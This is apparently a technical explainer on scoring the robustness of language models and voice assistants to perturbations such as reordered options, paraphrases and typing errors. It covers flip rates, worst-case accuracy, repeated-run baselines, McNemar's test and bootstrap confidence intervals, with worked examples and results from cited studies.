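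### Four scores on a small example

Suppose a tester has K versions of each input, counting the original as one of them. Four scores are common:

- **Average accuracy** is the share of an input's versions that the system gets right, averaged over inputs.
- **Worst-case accuracy** is the share of inputs for which the system gets every version right.
- **Pairwise agreement** is the share of an input's K(K − 1)/2 pairs of versions that have the same outcome, averaged over inputs.
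- **Flip rate** is the share of inputs for which at least two versions have different outcomes.

Only the two accuracies need the expected outcome. Here are three commands with four versions each, with wrong outcomes in italics:

| Expected outcome | Original | Typing error | Paraphrase | Added filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| thermostat to 18 | thermostat to 18 | thermostat to 18 | thermostat to 18 | thermostat to 18 |
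| play jazz | play jazz | *play podcast* | play jazz | *play audiobook* |
| alarm at 6:00 | *timer for 6 minutes* | *timer for 6 minutes* | *timer for 6 minutes* | *timer for 6 minutes* |

The scores are:

| Input | Versions right | All right? | Pairs that agree | Flips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| thermostat | 4 of 4 | yes | 6 of 6 | no |
| jazz | 2 of 4 | no | 1 of 6 | yes |
| alarm | 0 of 4 | no | 6 of 6 | no |
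| **Score** | **average: 50%** | **worst case: 33%** | **agreement: 72%** | **flip rate: 33%** |

A tester who used only the paraphrase would report an R1 of 100%, because both commands that worked in their original wording still work. With only the typing error, R1 would be 50%. With all three perturbations, R1 is 4/6 = 67% if it is averaged over versions, or 1/2 = 50% if a command must work in every version.

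Each input produces the right outcome on every version, the same wrong outcome on every version, or outcomes that differ between versions. Worst-case accuracy, the share of stable wrong inputs and the flip rate therefore add up to 100%. The jazz request counts as one flipping input whether one of its four outcomes differs from the other three or all four differ from each other. Pairwise agreement distinguishes these cases, because three of the six pairs agree in the first and none agree in the second.

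Faghih and colleagues call worst-case accuracy "reliable capability", and some researchers call the flip rate the "fluctuation rate". A flip rate based on grades such as "correct" and "incorrect", like the flips measure of Dutta and colleagues, doesn't count changes from one incorrect answer to another (I→I).

### Why scores need equal numbers of versions

Worst-case accuracy can only fall or stay the same as the tester adds versions of an input, because an input that has failed on one version still counts as a failure. The flip rate can only rise or stay the same, because two outcomes that differ will still differ however many more versions the tester adds.

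The effect can be large. Suppose an invented system has a 90% chance of getting each version right, independently of the others, and always makes the same mistake when it is wrong. Its expected scores are:

| Versions per input | Average accuracy | Pairwise agreement | Worst-case accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 82% | 81% | 18% |
| 4 | 90% | 82% | 66% | 34% |
| 6 | 90% | 82% | 53% | 47% |
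| 10 | 90% | 82% | 35% | 65% |

The system is the same in every row, but a study with ten versions of each input would report more than three times the flip rate of a study with two.

Real systems change in the same direction, but more slowly, because their failures cluster on difficult inputs. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 34 models about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, each in its original wording and five paraphrases. The share of questions answered consistently across versions fell with each added paraphrase. Adding the paraphrases in reverse order produced nearly the same decline, so it came from the number of versions, not from one unusually difficult paraphrase. With all six versions, the models gave at least two different answers to 15–30% of questions on average.

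A tester with many versions can work out what a smaller test would have found. If the system gets c of an input's K versions right, the probability that m versions drawn at random are all right is

C(c, m) / C(K, m)

where C(c, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from c. For the jazz request, c = 2 and K = 4, so two random versions are both right with probability 1/6. Worst-case accuracy for two versions is then (1 + 1/6 + 0)/3 = 39%, compared with 33% for four. The expected flip rate for two random versions is 1 minus pairwise agreement, or 28%. Pairwise agreement therefore has no tendency to drift as the number of versions grows, as long as the new versions are of the same kind.

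Another solution is to report separate results for different numbers of versions. *Hallucination-R1* (2026), which trains a model to write paraphrases that expose factual errors, counts failures under one paraphrase separately from failures under at least one of five. Each command in a test set should also have the same number of versions. If validity checks leave one command with six versions and another with two, the command with two has an easier worst case.

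Some studies also report best-case accuracy, the share of inputs for which the system gets at least one version right. Faghih and colleagues interpret it as knowledge the model has but doesn't reliably retrieve. Luck can inflate this score too. A system that guesses at random among four options has an 82% chance of being right at least once in six versions. The questions Faghih and colleagues use call for free-form answers, which are much harder to guess, but best-case accuracy still rises with every added version.

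### Reordered answer options

Four of the models that Lunardi and colleagues tested had identical accuracies on all six benchmarks, between 22% and 27%. They probably chose the same option number every time. The researchers kept the options in their original order, so a model that did this would look perfectly stable, though reordering the options would reveal the problem.

Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, tested 41 open-weight models on 12 benchmarks, asking each question once for every rotation of its options (ABCD, then DABC, and so on). A question with K options therefore has K versions, and each option appears exactly once in each position. A question flips if the model does not choose the same option in every version, whatever letter that option has. For example, Phi-3-mini answered A all four times when asked what type of energy a radiator gives off. A stood for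 heat, electrical, solar and light in turn, so the question flipped, and the model was right only once.

**Accuracy limits the flip rate.** Let A be the accuracy averaged over all K orderings of N questions. The model gives NK answers, of which NK(1 − A) are wrong. Every flipping question contributes at least one wrong answer, because it has two different answers and only one can be right. There can't be more flipping questions than wrong answers, so

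flip rate ≤ min(1, K(1 − A))

With four orderings and an accuracy of 95%, at most 20% of questions can flip. At an accuracy of 75% or below, the formula sets no limit. Every question that the model doesn't get right in all K orderings contributes at least one wrong answer, so by the same argument, worst-case accuracy is at least 1 − K(1 − A), or 80% with four orderings and 95% accuracy.

A model's accuracies under any two orderings can differ by at most the flip rate. If a question doesn't flip, the model gives the same answer under both orderings, so it is either right both times or wrong both times, and the question adds equally to both accuracies. Any difference must come from the questions that flip.

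**A pooled bias score has two parts.** Researchers often measure a preference for certain letters by pooling all of a model's answers and calculating how unevenly they fall on A, B, C and D. One such score is the standard deviation of the four shares. If a question doesn't flip, the chosen option visits every position once, so its answers fall evenly on all four letters. Only flipping questions can make the shares uneven. If f is the share of all answers on a letter and g is the share among flipping questions, then

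f − 1/K = flip rate × (g − 1/K)

Taking the standard deviation (SD) over the letters gives

SD(f) = flip rate × SD(g)

Ok and colleagues call SD(g) the positional skew. Two invented models show why the split matters:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 40% | 10% |
| Flipping questions: share of answers on A | 40% | 85% |
| Flipping questions: share on each other letter | 20% | 5% |
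| Positional skew | 0.087 | 0.346 |
| All questions: share of answers on A | 31% | 31% |
| **Pooled score** | **0.035** | **0.035** |

Both models answer A 31% of the time and have the same pooled score. But the order of the options affects model X on four times as many questions as model Y, while model Y is much more biased toward A on the few questions where order matters.

The split also reveals how remedies work. Ok and colleagues compared PriDe, which estimates a model's preference for each letter and removes it from the probabilities, with a method that asks each question again in reverse order and multiplies each option's two probabilities. These are the average results on benchmarks with at least three options:

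| | No remedy | PriDe | Reverse order | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap in accuracy between positions of the right answer | 16.7 points | 9.6 | 8.2 | 5.3 |
| Change in accuracy | – | +0.5 points | +2.8 | +2.9 |
| Change in share of stable wrong questions | – | +0.3 points | +6.2 | +6.6 |

The two remedies narrow the accuracy gap by similar amounts. PriDe typically lowered the skew by about a third and hardly changed the flip rate. The reverse-order method removed about a third of the flips, but roughly two in five of the questions that stopped flipping ended up with a consistently wrong answer. Those questions improve the flip rate but not worst-case accuracy, so it is safer to report both.

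### What carries over to other perturbations

Both limits also apply to typing errors, paraphrases and speech errors, provided that all versions of an input share one expected outcome. If a voice assistant has an average accuracy of 98% over six versions of each command, at most 12% of the commands can flip. The accuracies for any two of the six versions can't differ by more than the flip rate.

The split into flip rate and skew needs balanced reorderings, in which every option appears equally often in every position, and paraphrases have no positions to balance. Even for reordered options, random sets of four orderings left the pooled score about a sixth away from the product of flip rate and skew in the typical case, and more than two thirds away in the worst. When the orderings are unbalanced, a model that always chooses the same option can look biased towards a letter because the tester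 showed that option under that letter more often. Ok and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the unevenness that the stable questions contribute.

A weaker version of the split works for class labels. Commands whose outcome stays the same after a perturbation add equally to the label counts before and after it, so any change in a label's frequency comes from the commands whose outcome changed. If podcast labels rise from 10% to 13% of all outcomes and the outcome changes for 12% of commands, the podcast share among those commands has risen by 3/12, or 25 percentage points.

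### Graded severity

The four scores weight one dropped letter the same as three paragraphs of irrelevant background. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* instead grades perturbations from level 1 (L1) to level 5 (L5). The study expands 100 grade-school maths problems into 4,473 tests in seven families. Six families leave the right answer unchanged, while the seventh makes the problem unanswerable, so the model should refuse or point out the fault.

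For five families, the level depends on how much of the text changes:

size of change = 1 − 2M/T

M is the number of matching characters, and T is the combined length of the two texts. For conflicting instructions, the level depends on how forceful the instruction is, from a mild suggestion to a fake administrator's command. The study reports three measures:

- **Accuracy** at each level, with L0 for the original problems.
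- **Stability**, which is accuracy with each test weighted by its size of change: Σ(correctness × size) / Σ(size).
- **Collapse Point**, the lowest level at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's own accuracy on the original problems.

The table shows Stability, with the Collapse Point in brackets where there was one:

| | o4-mini | gemini-2.5-flash | gpt-4o-mini | phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
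| Accuracy on original problems | 0.980 | 0.943 | 0.893 | 0.723 |
| Paraphrases | 0.965 | 0.917 | 0.867 | 0.685 |
| Typing errors and other noise | 0.989 | 0.935 | 0.853 | 0.472 (L2) |
| Changed layout | 0.985 | 0.946 | 0.812 | 0.732 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 0.966 | 0.947 | 0.683 (L1) | 0.729 |
| Extra background | 0.990 | 0.934 | 0.648 (L3) | 0.776 |
| Conflicting instructions | 0.871 (L5) | 0.740 (L5) | 0.692 (L2) | 0.561 (L4) |
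| Unanswerable problems | 0.695 (L3) | 0.662 (L3) | 0.709 (L3) | 0.768 (L5) |

Scoring each family of perturbations separately shows differences between models that one overall score would hide. Irrelevant sentences hardly affected phi4-mini, the weakest model on the original problems, but gpt-4o-mini's performance dropped sharply at the mildest level. The pattern was reversed for typing errors.

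With all families combined, accuracy fell from 98% on the original problems to 65% at L5 for o4-mini, and from 89% to 41% for gpt-4o-mini. Much of that fall has little to do with severity, because the levels for unanswerable problems are five different kinds of fault rather than increasing degrees of one. All four models recognised 92–95% of problems with missing information (L1), but three of them recognised only 7–8% of problems with impossible premises (L5).

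### Is a larger change a harder one?

Stability assumes that tests with more changed characters deserve more weight. Two versions of the thermostat command show the problem:

| Version of "set the thermostat to eighteen" | Size of change |
|---|---|
| set the thermos tat to eighteen | 0.016 |
| okay so could you please set the thermostat to eighteen | 0.294 |

The polite version gets 18 times the weight of the split word, although the split word is probably harder for many systems. A system that handles only one of the two has an accuracy of 50% in either case, but its Stability is 95% if it handles the polite version and 5% if it handles the split word.

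The study's results also conflict with the assumption. Conflicting instructions leave the original problem intact and change relatively little text, but they produced the lowest Stability of any answer-preserving family for the two strongest models. Extra background adds a lot of text, yet o4-mini and phi4-mini scored higher with it than on the original problems. For unanswerable problems, accuracy ranged from 0.55 to 0.73 across models and Stability from 0.66 to 0.77. The weighting raised the range, which suggests models tended to do better on the larger changes.

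*Hallucination-R1* found something similar among paraphrases alone. Those that made a small language model fail had much the same range of lengths and grammatical complexity as those that didn't.

A more sensible weight would be the share of other systems that fail on the same version. This weight uses only outcomes, but it would depend on which systems the tester includes. Reporting accuracy separately for each family and level requires no weights.

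The Collapse Point is the first level at which accuracy falls below the threshold, even if accuracy recovers at the next level, so a chance dip can determine it. The threshold also depends on the model, at 78% for o4-mini and 58% for phi4-mini. A model-specific threshold makes sense for paraphrased maths problems, but skill at solving problems is a poor baseline for recognising that a problem has no answer. An accuracy of 70% on unanswerable problems would count as a collapse for o4-mini but not for phi4-mini.

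### Estimating the full flip rate from a few versions

Testing every ordering quickly becomes expensive, since four options have 24 orderings and five have 120. Goliakova, Renard and colleagues (2025), in *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks*, ran ten models with fewer than ten billion parameters on 17 tasks in every possible ordering. They then checked how well the flip rate from a few orderings predicted the full rate. They measured this with R², which is 1 if the full rate follows exactly from the partial one along a straight line and 0 if the partial rate is no help:

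| Orderings used | R² |
|---|---|
| every rotation of the options | 0.953 |
| random set of the same size | 0.941 |
| original and reverse order | 0.829 |
| random pair | 0.479 |

Four or five orderings predict the full flip rate well, but a random pair is unreliable. The original and reverse order probably do better than a random pair because reversing four options moves all of them, while two random orderings may leave some in place. Worst-case accuracy over the rotations also predicted the full flip rate well (R² = 0.923), and it followed accuracy on the original order more closely than the partial flip rate did (0.961 compared with 0.897).

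The partial flip rate can be lower than the full rate even when R² is high. Ok and colleagues ran eight models on four benchmarks with all 24 orderings, and the average flip rate was 37.7% for the four rotations and 47.2% for the full set. The rotations and the full set ranked the combinations of model and benchmark almost identically, so the rotations are suitable for comparisons but understate how often order can matter. They also can't show that an individual question is stable, because about one in ten questions that were stable under the rotations flipped under another balanced set of four orderings.

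The flip rate also depends on which orderings are chosen. Goliakova and colleagues drew 100 random sets for each task and found that the rate varied considerably from set to set, especially with pairs. A tester comparing systems should therefore give all of them the same orderings.

No one can list every paraphrase of a command, so there is no full flip rate to predict. A tester can still write a large pool of paraphrases for a small sample of commands, then check how many are needed before the ranking of systems stops changing. That number applies only to the kind of paraphrase tested. The five paraphrases that Lunardi and colleagues used for each question all came from one model and one prompt, and real users vary their wording much more.

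## Chance variation and fair comparison between systems

A language model that picks its words partly at random can answer the same question differently each time. Making it always choose the most probable next word doesn't fully solve the problem. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) cites studies in which hosted models gave different outputs for repeated requests, even under settings that should have prevented this. If such a model's outcome changes after a perturbation, it might also have changed without the perturbation.

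*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) separates the two causes using terms from psychological testing. Sampling stability is how consistent a model's responses are across runs of the same prompt, and perturbation stability is how consistent they are across versions of the prompt that differ in irrelevant details. If a system's responses vary from run to run, all six robustness scores combine both kinds of stability.

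### What R1 measures when nothing changes

Suppose a system gets command i right with probability pᵢ on each run, independently of other runs. A tester runs the original text twice and treats the second run as if it came from a perturbed text. The system is right on the first run with probability pᵢ and right on both with probability pᵢ². Writing E for the average over commands, this gives

R1 ≈ E[p²] / E[p]

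Let half the commands have p = 1 and the other half p = 0.5. Then E[p²] = 0.625, E[p] = 0.75 and R1 is about 0.83. For 1,000 commands, the expected counts are:

| Commands | Right both times | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 with p = 1 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 500 with p = 0.5 | 125 | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| **all** | **625** | **125** | **125** | **125** |

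A tester who saw only the score would conclude that the perturbation breaks one in six working commands, although there was no perturbation.

This happens because R1 includes only the commands that the system got right on the first run. Of those 750 commands, 250 are uncertain ones on which the system was lucky, and half of these fail on the second run. R1 excludes the 250 uncertain commands on which the system was unlucky, so it doesn't count the half that succeed on the second run. In the same way, patients selected for one unusually high blood pressure reading tend to have a lower one next time, with or without treatment.

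Accuracy does not have this bias. It is 75% on both runs because 125 repairs offset 125 failures. The other five scores fall below 1, even those that count repairs in the system's favour. R13 is 625/875 = 0.71 and R13+ is 750/875 = 0.86.

If a system always returns the same outcome for the same text, every pᵢ is 0 or 1, so p² = p and R1 is 1. The small classifiers that Kubis and colleagues tested probably behave this way, so their scores need no correction, unlike those of most assistants built on large language models.

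### Repeated-run baselines

The correction is to run the original text a second time and compute the same score between the two runs. Let qᵢ be the probability that the system gets the perturbed version of command i right:

- R1 with the perturbation ≈ E[pq] / E[p]
- R1 for the repeated run ≈ E[p²] / E[p]
- repeated run minus perturbation ≈ E[p(p − q)] / E[p]

The last line is the average drop in the probability of a correct outcome, weighted toward commands the system usually gets right. It is zero if the perturbation changes none of the probabilities, no matter how random the system is.

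If a perturbation lowers the success probability of the uncertain commands from p = 0.5 to q = 0.3, R1 is 575/750 = 0.77, so 23% of the commands that worked in the original run fail in the perturbed one. Rerunning the commands without the perturbation would produce about 17 of those 23 percentage points, and the perturbation adds fewer than 7.

The baseline must use the same commands, settings and number of requests. The number of requests matters because some scores count a command as failed if it fails once. If the system in the example had to get each command right on all eight identical requests, it would keep only 67% of its initial successes. Comparing eight perturbed versions with a single repeat would wrongly attribute much of that loss to the perturbations.

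### How large the baseline is in practice

Ok and colleagues ran their option-reordering test on three closed models, whose developers keep the internals private. They asked each model a set of MMLU questions in four orders, then asked the first order again. Since a repeat involves two requests, they compared it with pairs of different orders and not with the flip rate over all four:

| Model | Same order asked twice: answers that changed | Two different orders: answers that changed | Flip rate over four orders |
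|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6.1-sol | 1.7% | 1.6% | 3.6% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 6.2% | 6.7% | 11.6% |
| gpt-6-luna | 16.8% | 21.0% | 34.2% |

For the first two models, reordering the options changed answers about as often as repeating the question. Only gpt-6-luna changed its answers more often after reordering than after repetition, by 4.2 percentage points. The researchers report that the bootstrap interval for this difference excludes zero, but don't give its endpoints. Most of gpt-6-luna's changes would probably have occurred without any reordering, so its flip rate of 34.2% would, on its own, greatly overstate how much the order matters.

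Order may still affect the other two models. The MMLU subset has only 535 questions, so the comparison could easily miss an effect of a point or two.

Smaller tests are even harder to interpret. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) checks how often models that grade answers change their verdict when someone paraphrases the grading instructions. GPT-OSS 120B changed 4 of 46 verdicts after a paraphrase, but it changed verdicts at about the same rate (8 of 91) when the instructions stayed the same, so the first result does not show sensitivity to wording. GPT-5.4 changed 1 of 48 verdicts after a paraphrase and 5 of 96 on a repeat.

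In other studies, the perturbation had a much larger effect than chance variation. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests models that watch a robot and score its progress on a task. Each model scored 300 pairs, each made up of a robot's recorded attempt and an instruction, ten times per pair. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.09 across these repeats but 0.52 across paraphrases of the instruction.

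A system can answer identical requests consistently and still be fragile. In *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (2026), GPT-6 Luna Decisions always gave the same decision when the researchers repeated a request, but reversing the order of the options changed 23% of its classifications.

*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in a family of models. Jev, from TypeSafe, estimates a probability for each option in a list instead of writing an answer. The researchers asked 1,700 multiple-choice questions in eight different orders and eight times in the original order. Twelve imitations of Jev chose the same option in all eight identical requests for 92–100% of questions. After reordering, they gave wrong answers to between 23% and 64% of the questions they had first answered correctly.

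A repeated run therefore helps a tester interpret a robustness score but can't replace one. It matters most for models that write their answers with some randomness, and least for models that choose from a list and nearly always give the same answer.

### Other edits as a baseline

Testers can repeat a run to see whether a perturbation has any effect, but they need a different baseline to see whether one kind of perturbation does more harm than others. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When the researchers instead paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, the model changed 14.1% of its answers. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% rate alone is not good evidence of gender bias.

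They recommend using a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text as the edit under study. When they reanalysed an earlier study that had reported sensitivity to patients' gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant.

A tester measuring overall robustness shouldn't subtract the paraphrase rate, because changing a diagnosis after a harmless paraphrase is itself a failure. As a baseline, the paraphrase rate helps answer narrower questions, such as whether misheard names do more harm than other misheard words in a voice assistant.

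### A steady score can hide many changes

Arora and Liu (2026), in *AutoOnboarder*, tested software agents that fill in insurance forms for genetic sequencing. An agent should submit the form if the patient's record is in order, and otherwise stop and explain the problem. The researchers ran two agents three times each on the same 180 cases. Neither agent ever filled in a valid form perfectly, so all their successes came from the 141 cases that contained an error. The number of successes in each run follows from the published percentages:

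| Agent | Successes in each run | Standard deviation of the score | Cases that changed between success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| cost goal of $0.10 per case | 87, 83, 84 | 0.007 | 19 |
| cost goal of $0.04 per case | 91, 96, 92 | 0.009 | 24 |

The best and worst runs of each agent differ by only four or five successes, but about five times as many cases changed outcome between runs. The number of changed cases rises to 70 for one agent and 77 for the other when it includes changes in behaviour that don't affect success or failure, such as submitting a faulty form in one run and stopping in another.

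The gap between the two kinds of figure is what chance would produce. In the earlier example with 1,000 commands, about 250 outcomes change between two runs. These changes go in both directions at random, so they mostly cancel, and the typical net change is about √250 ≈ 16 commands. The number of changes grows in proportion to the test set, but the net change grows only with the square root of its size. A larger test set therefore makes accuracy look steadier even if the system is just as erratic on each command.

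### McNemar's test

When accuracy falls after a perturbation, a tester needs to know whether the fall could be chance. McNemar's test uses only the samples on which correctness changed. If the perturbation has no overall effect on accuracy, each of these samples is equally likely to be a failure (C→I) or a repair (I→C), so n1 and n3 should be about equal. The statistic is

(n1 − n3)² / (n1 + n3)

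If there is no real effect, the test statistic (failures − repairs)²/(failures + repairs) exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. The domain classifier with the FastSpeech voice had 133 failures and 16 repairs, which gives 117²/149 ≈ 92, so chance can't plausibly explain the loss.

If few samples changed, it is better to calculate the probability directly, as for coin tosses. Five failures and no repairs have a two-sided probability of 2 × (½)⁵ = 6.3%, and six have 3.1%. A test with fewer than six changes therefore cannot reach the usual 5% threshold.

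Randomness in the system biases R1 but not McNemar's test. Two runs on identical text produce equal numbers of failures and repairs on average, so the expected difference between the two counts is zero.

The test ignores I→I changes and every stable sample. It gives 92 for 133 failures and 16 repairs whether they come from 1,150 commands or a million, so it can't show how common failures are. It is also a poor guide to which system is more robust. Systems A and B, the invented pair that each lost two points of accuracy on 1,000 commands, illustrate this:

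| | C→I | I→C | McNemar statistic | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 20 | 0 | 20.0 | 97.8% |
| System B | 90 | 70 | 2.5 | 90.0% |

The loss is statistically significant for system A but not for system B, even though system B breaks more than four times as many working commands as system A. System B's repairs make its net loss harder to distinguish from chance.

When Song and colleagues reversed the options, one imitation of Jev, AutoTrust-JEV-9B, had 167 failures, 170 repairs and 377 changes between wrong options. It changed its choice on 42% of the questions, but the McNemar statistic is only 0.03. A report of "no significant change in accuracy" therefore doesn't show that a model is robust.

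### A confidence interval for R1

R1 is a proportion, so the usual formula for a 95% confidence interval applies:

R1 ± 1.96 × √(R1 × (1 − R1) / |D|)

For the classifier, R1 is 939/1,072 = 0.876 and |D| is 1,072. The interval is 0.876 ± 0.020, or 0.856 to 0.896. The Wilson interval, which is more reliable for small samples and for scores near 0 or 1, gives almost the same result here, 0.855 to 0.894.

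The interval covers only chance variation in which commands ended up in the test set. It doesn't cover a change of voice, recogniser or dataset. With the Tacotron voice, the same classifier had an R1 of 0.908, which lies outside the interval.

The formula also assumes that every sample is independent. That is wrong if the test set contains several versions of each command, because a command that fails in one version is more likely to fail in the others. Suppose a tester writes ten versions of each of 200 commands, and a system gets 80% of the 2,000 versions right. The margin of error depends on how closely the versions of a command go together:

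| Versions of the same command | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| succeed or fail independently | ±1.8 points |
| have a correlation of 0.5 | ±4.1 points |
| always succeed or fail together | ±5.5 points |

In the last row, the extra nine versions add no information, and the test is only as precise as one with 200 samples.

### Resampling original inputs

A bootstrap handles this problem without a formula for the correlation. It imitates collecting a new test set by drawing from the existing one:

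1. Draw as many original inputs as the test set contains, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. For each input drawn, include all its versions and every system's outcomes on them.
3. Recompute the score, including its domain D.
4. Repeat this at least 1,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Drawing individual versions instead would treat them as independent and make the interval too narrow. Ackerman and colleagues point out that such a draw may include the perturbed versions of an input but not the original, leaving nothing to compare them with. They therefore calculate one score for each group, made up of an original input and its perturbed versions, and resample those scores.

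When several inputs share a source, such as questions about one passage, the tester should draw whole sources. Song and colleagues do this with 2,000 draws. More generally, the unit to draw depends on the claim. Ok and colleagues draw whole models for many of their results because their claims are about models in general, not just new questions.

To compare two systems, the tester should calculate the difference between their scores within each draw, so that both are scored on the same easy and hard commands, and then check whether the interval for that difference excludes zero. Checking whether two separate intervals overlap is less reliable, because they can overlap even when the difference is significant.

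### A perfect score for a useless system

Statistical tests don't help if the score favours the wrong system. A program that always sets the thermostat to 18 makes no C→I, I→I or I→C changes, so n1 = n2 = n3 = 0. The numerator and denominator of every score are then equal, and all six scores are 1, provided 18 is right for at least one command in the test set. Otherwise R1, R13 and R13+ are undefined. The program would also pass a repeated-run check, and its bootstrap interval for R123 would run from 1 to 1, so of these measures only accuracy would show the problem.

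Working assistants can have a milder form of this fault. Suppose an assistant gives the same apology for every request it doesn't understand. Those outcomes count as stable wrong, so they raise R123, R12 and R123+. Another assistant that makes a different guess each time gets lower scores for the same number of mistakes. The difference may be fair if a later module depends on the outcome, but users can't tell from it which assistant understands more.

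### Each system gets its own test set

A more capable system gets more difficult commands right on the original text, so R1 tests it on those too, and they are often the ones that a perturbation breaks. In this invented example, two systems receive 700 easy and 300 hard commands, and neither makes any repairs:

| | Smaller system | Larger system |
|---|---|---|
| Easy commands right on the original text | 700 | 700 |
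| Of these, still right after the perturbation | 651 (93%) | 665 (95%) |
| Hard commands right on the original text | 0 | 200 |
| Of these, still right after the perturbation | – | 120 (60%) |
| **R1** | **651/700 = 93%** | **785/900 = 87%** |
| **Right after the perturbation, all commands** | **65%** | **79%** |

The larger system does better on both kinds of command but has the lower R1, because the smaller system got no hard commands right initially and so could not go from right to wrong on any of them.

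R13 and R13+ also use different samples for different systems, because they cover only commands that a system gets right at least once. R12's samples vary too, because it leaves out each system's own repairs. R123 and R123+ cover every altered text, so they use the same samples for all systems that receive the same transcripts, but accuracy still influences both scores.

### The flip rate falls with accuracy

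Across 41 models and 12 benchmarks, Ok and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.95 between flip rate and accuracy, with a 95% interval from −0.96 to −0.93. A correlation of −1 would mean that ranking models from lowest to highest flip rate gave exactly the same order as ranking them from most to least accurate. At −0.95, the two orders are nearly the same.

Part of the negative correlation between accuracy and flip rate is arithmetic, because a very accurate model gives few wrong answers and so can't flip often. But that limit doesn't apply to four-option questions when accuracy is 75% or lower, and the correlation there was still −0.88. It was −0.89 when the researchers measured accuracy and flip rate on different benchmarks.

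Uncertainty probably explains much of the rest. Answers flipped mainly when the model gave its two leading options similar probabilities. This held even among questions that the model got wrong in every order, so uncertainty isn't just another measure of accuracy.

The correlation between accuracy and robustness may be weaker outside multiple-choice tests, and it depends on how robustness is measured. Among the seven models that Ackerman and colleagues tested, the most accurate were only moderately robust, and Flan-T5-XXL was the most robust despite somewhat lower accuracy. However, their score favours models with many wrong answers. Whether the correlation is strong or weak, a difference in flip rate is most informative between systems with similar accuracy.

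Developers can also lower the flip rate without making a system more accurate. For example, a system that takes a majority vote over a fixed set of orders returns the same option whatever order the user supplies, so its flip rate is zero even if the vote often picks wrong answers. Song and colleagues found that voting improved Jev's accuracy only modestly, and that Jev was often wrong even when it chose the same option in all eight orders.

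Combining each order with its reverse also makes the model consistently wrong on some questions. In nine out of ten of these cases, the method settled on the option that the model had already chosen most often. About 38% of these questions had already been wrong in every order, so users lost nothing when the method replaced several wrong answers with one. The flip rate counts questions that became consistently wrong the same as questions that became consistently right.

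### Which comparison to trust

**Using a shared set of samples** removes the advantage a weaker system gets from being scored on easier samples. In the invented example, both systems got the 700 easy commands right on the original text, and the larger system leads by 95% to 93% on those commands. Song and colleagues made this comparison for eight models, using only questions that all eight models first answered correctly. Four of the six ordinary language models still kept more of their correct answers than Jev did, so differences in the questions can't explain Jev's weaker result.

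The shared set leaves out the hard commands that only the better system can handle. It also shrinks with each additional system, and one very weak system can reduce it to the easiest commands, which may change how the other systems rank. If the systems' results vary from run to run, chance still affects which commands enter the set, so each system needs a repeated-run baseline on the shared set.

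**Reporting accuracy beside the score** takes almost no effort and exposes a system that always gives the same answer. In the example, it also shows that the larger system is more accurate after the perturbation, at 79% against 65%. But it leaves readers to judge how much accuracy is worth a given loss of robustness, and it doesn't separate I→I changes from stable wrong outcomes.

If a paper can include only one thing, publishing all five counts is better than either of these. Readers can use them to calculate both accuracies, all six scores and McNemar's statistic, and can choose their own weights for each kind of change. If a system varies between runs, a second row with the counts from a repeated run also lets readers correct for that variation.

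Even the full counts don't show which commands two systems have in common, so readers can't use them to build a shared set or to bootstrap the difference between the systems. Both require the outcome for each sample. A company that can't release its users' requests could still publish the outcomes as arbitrary code numbers, with a label linking versions of the same original command.
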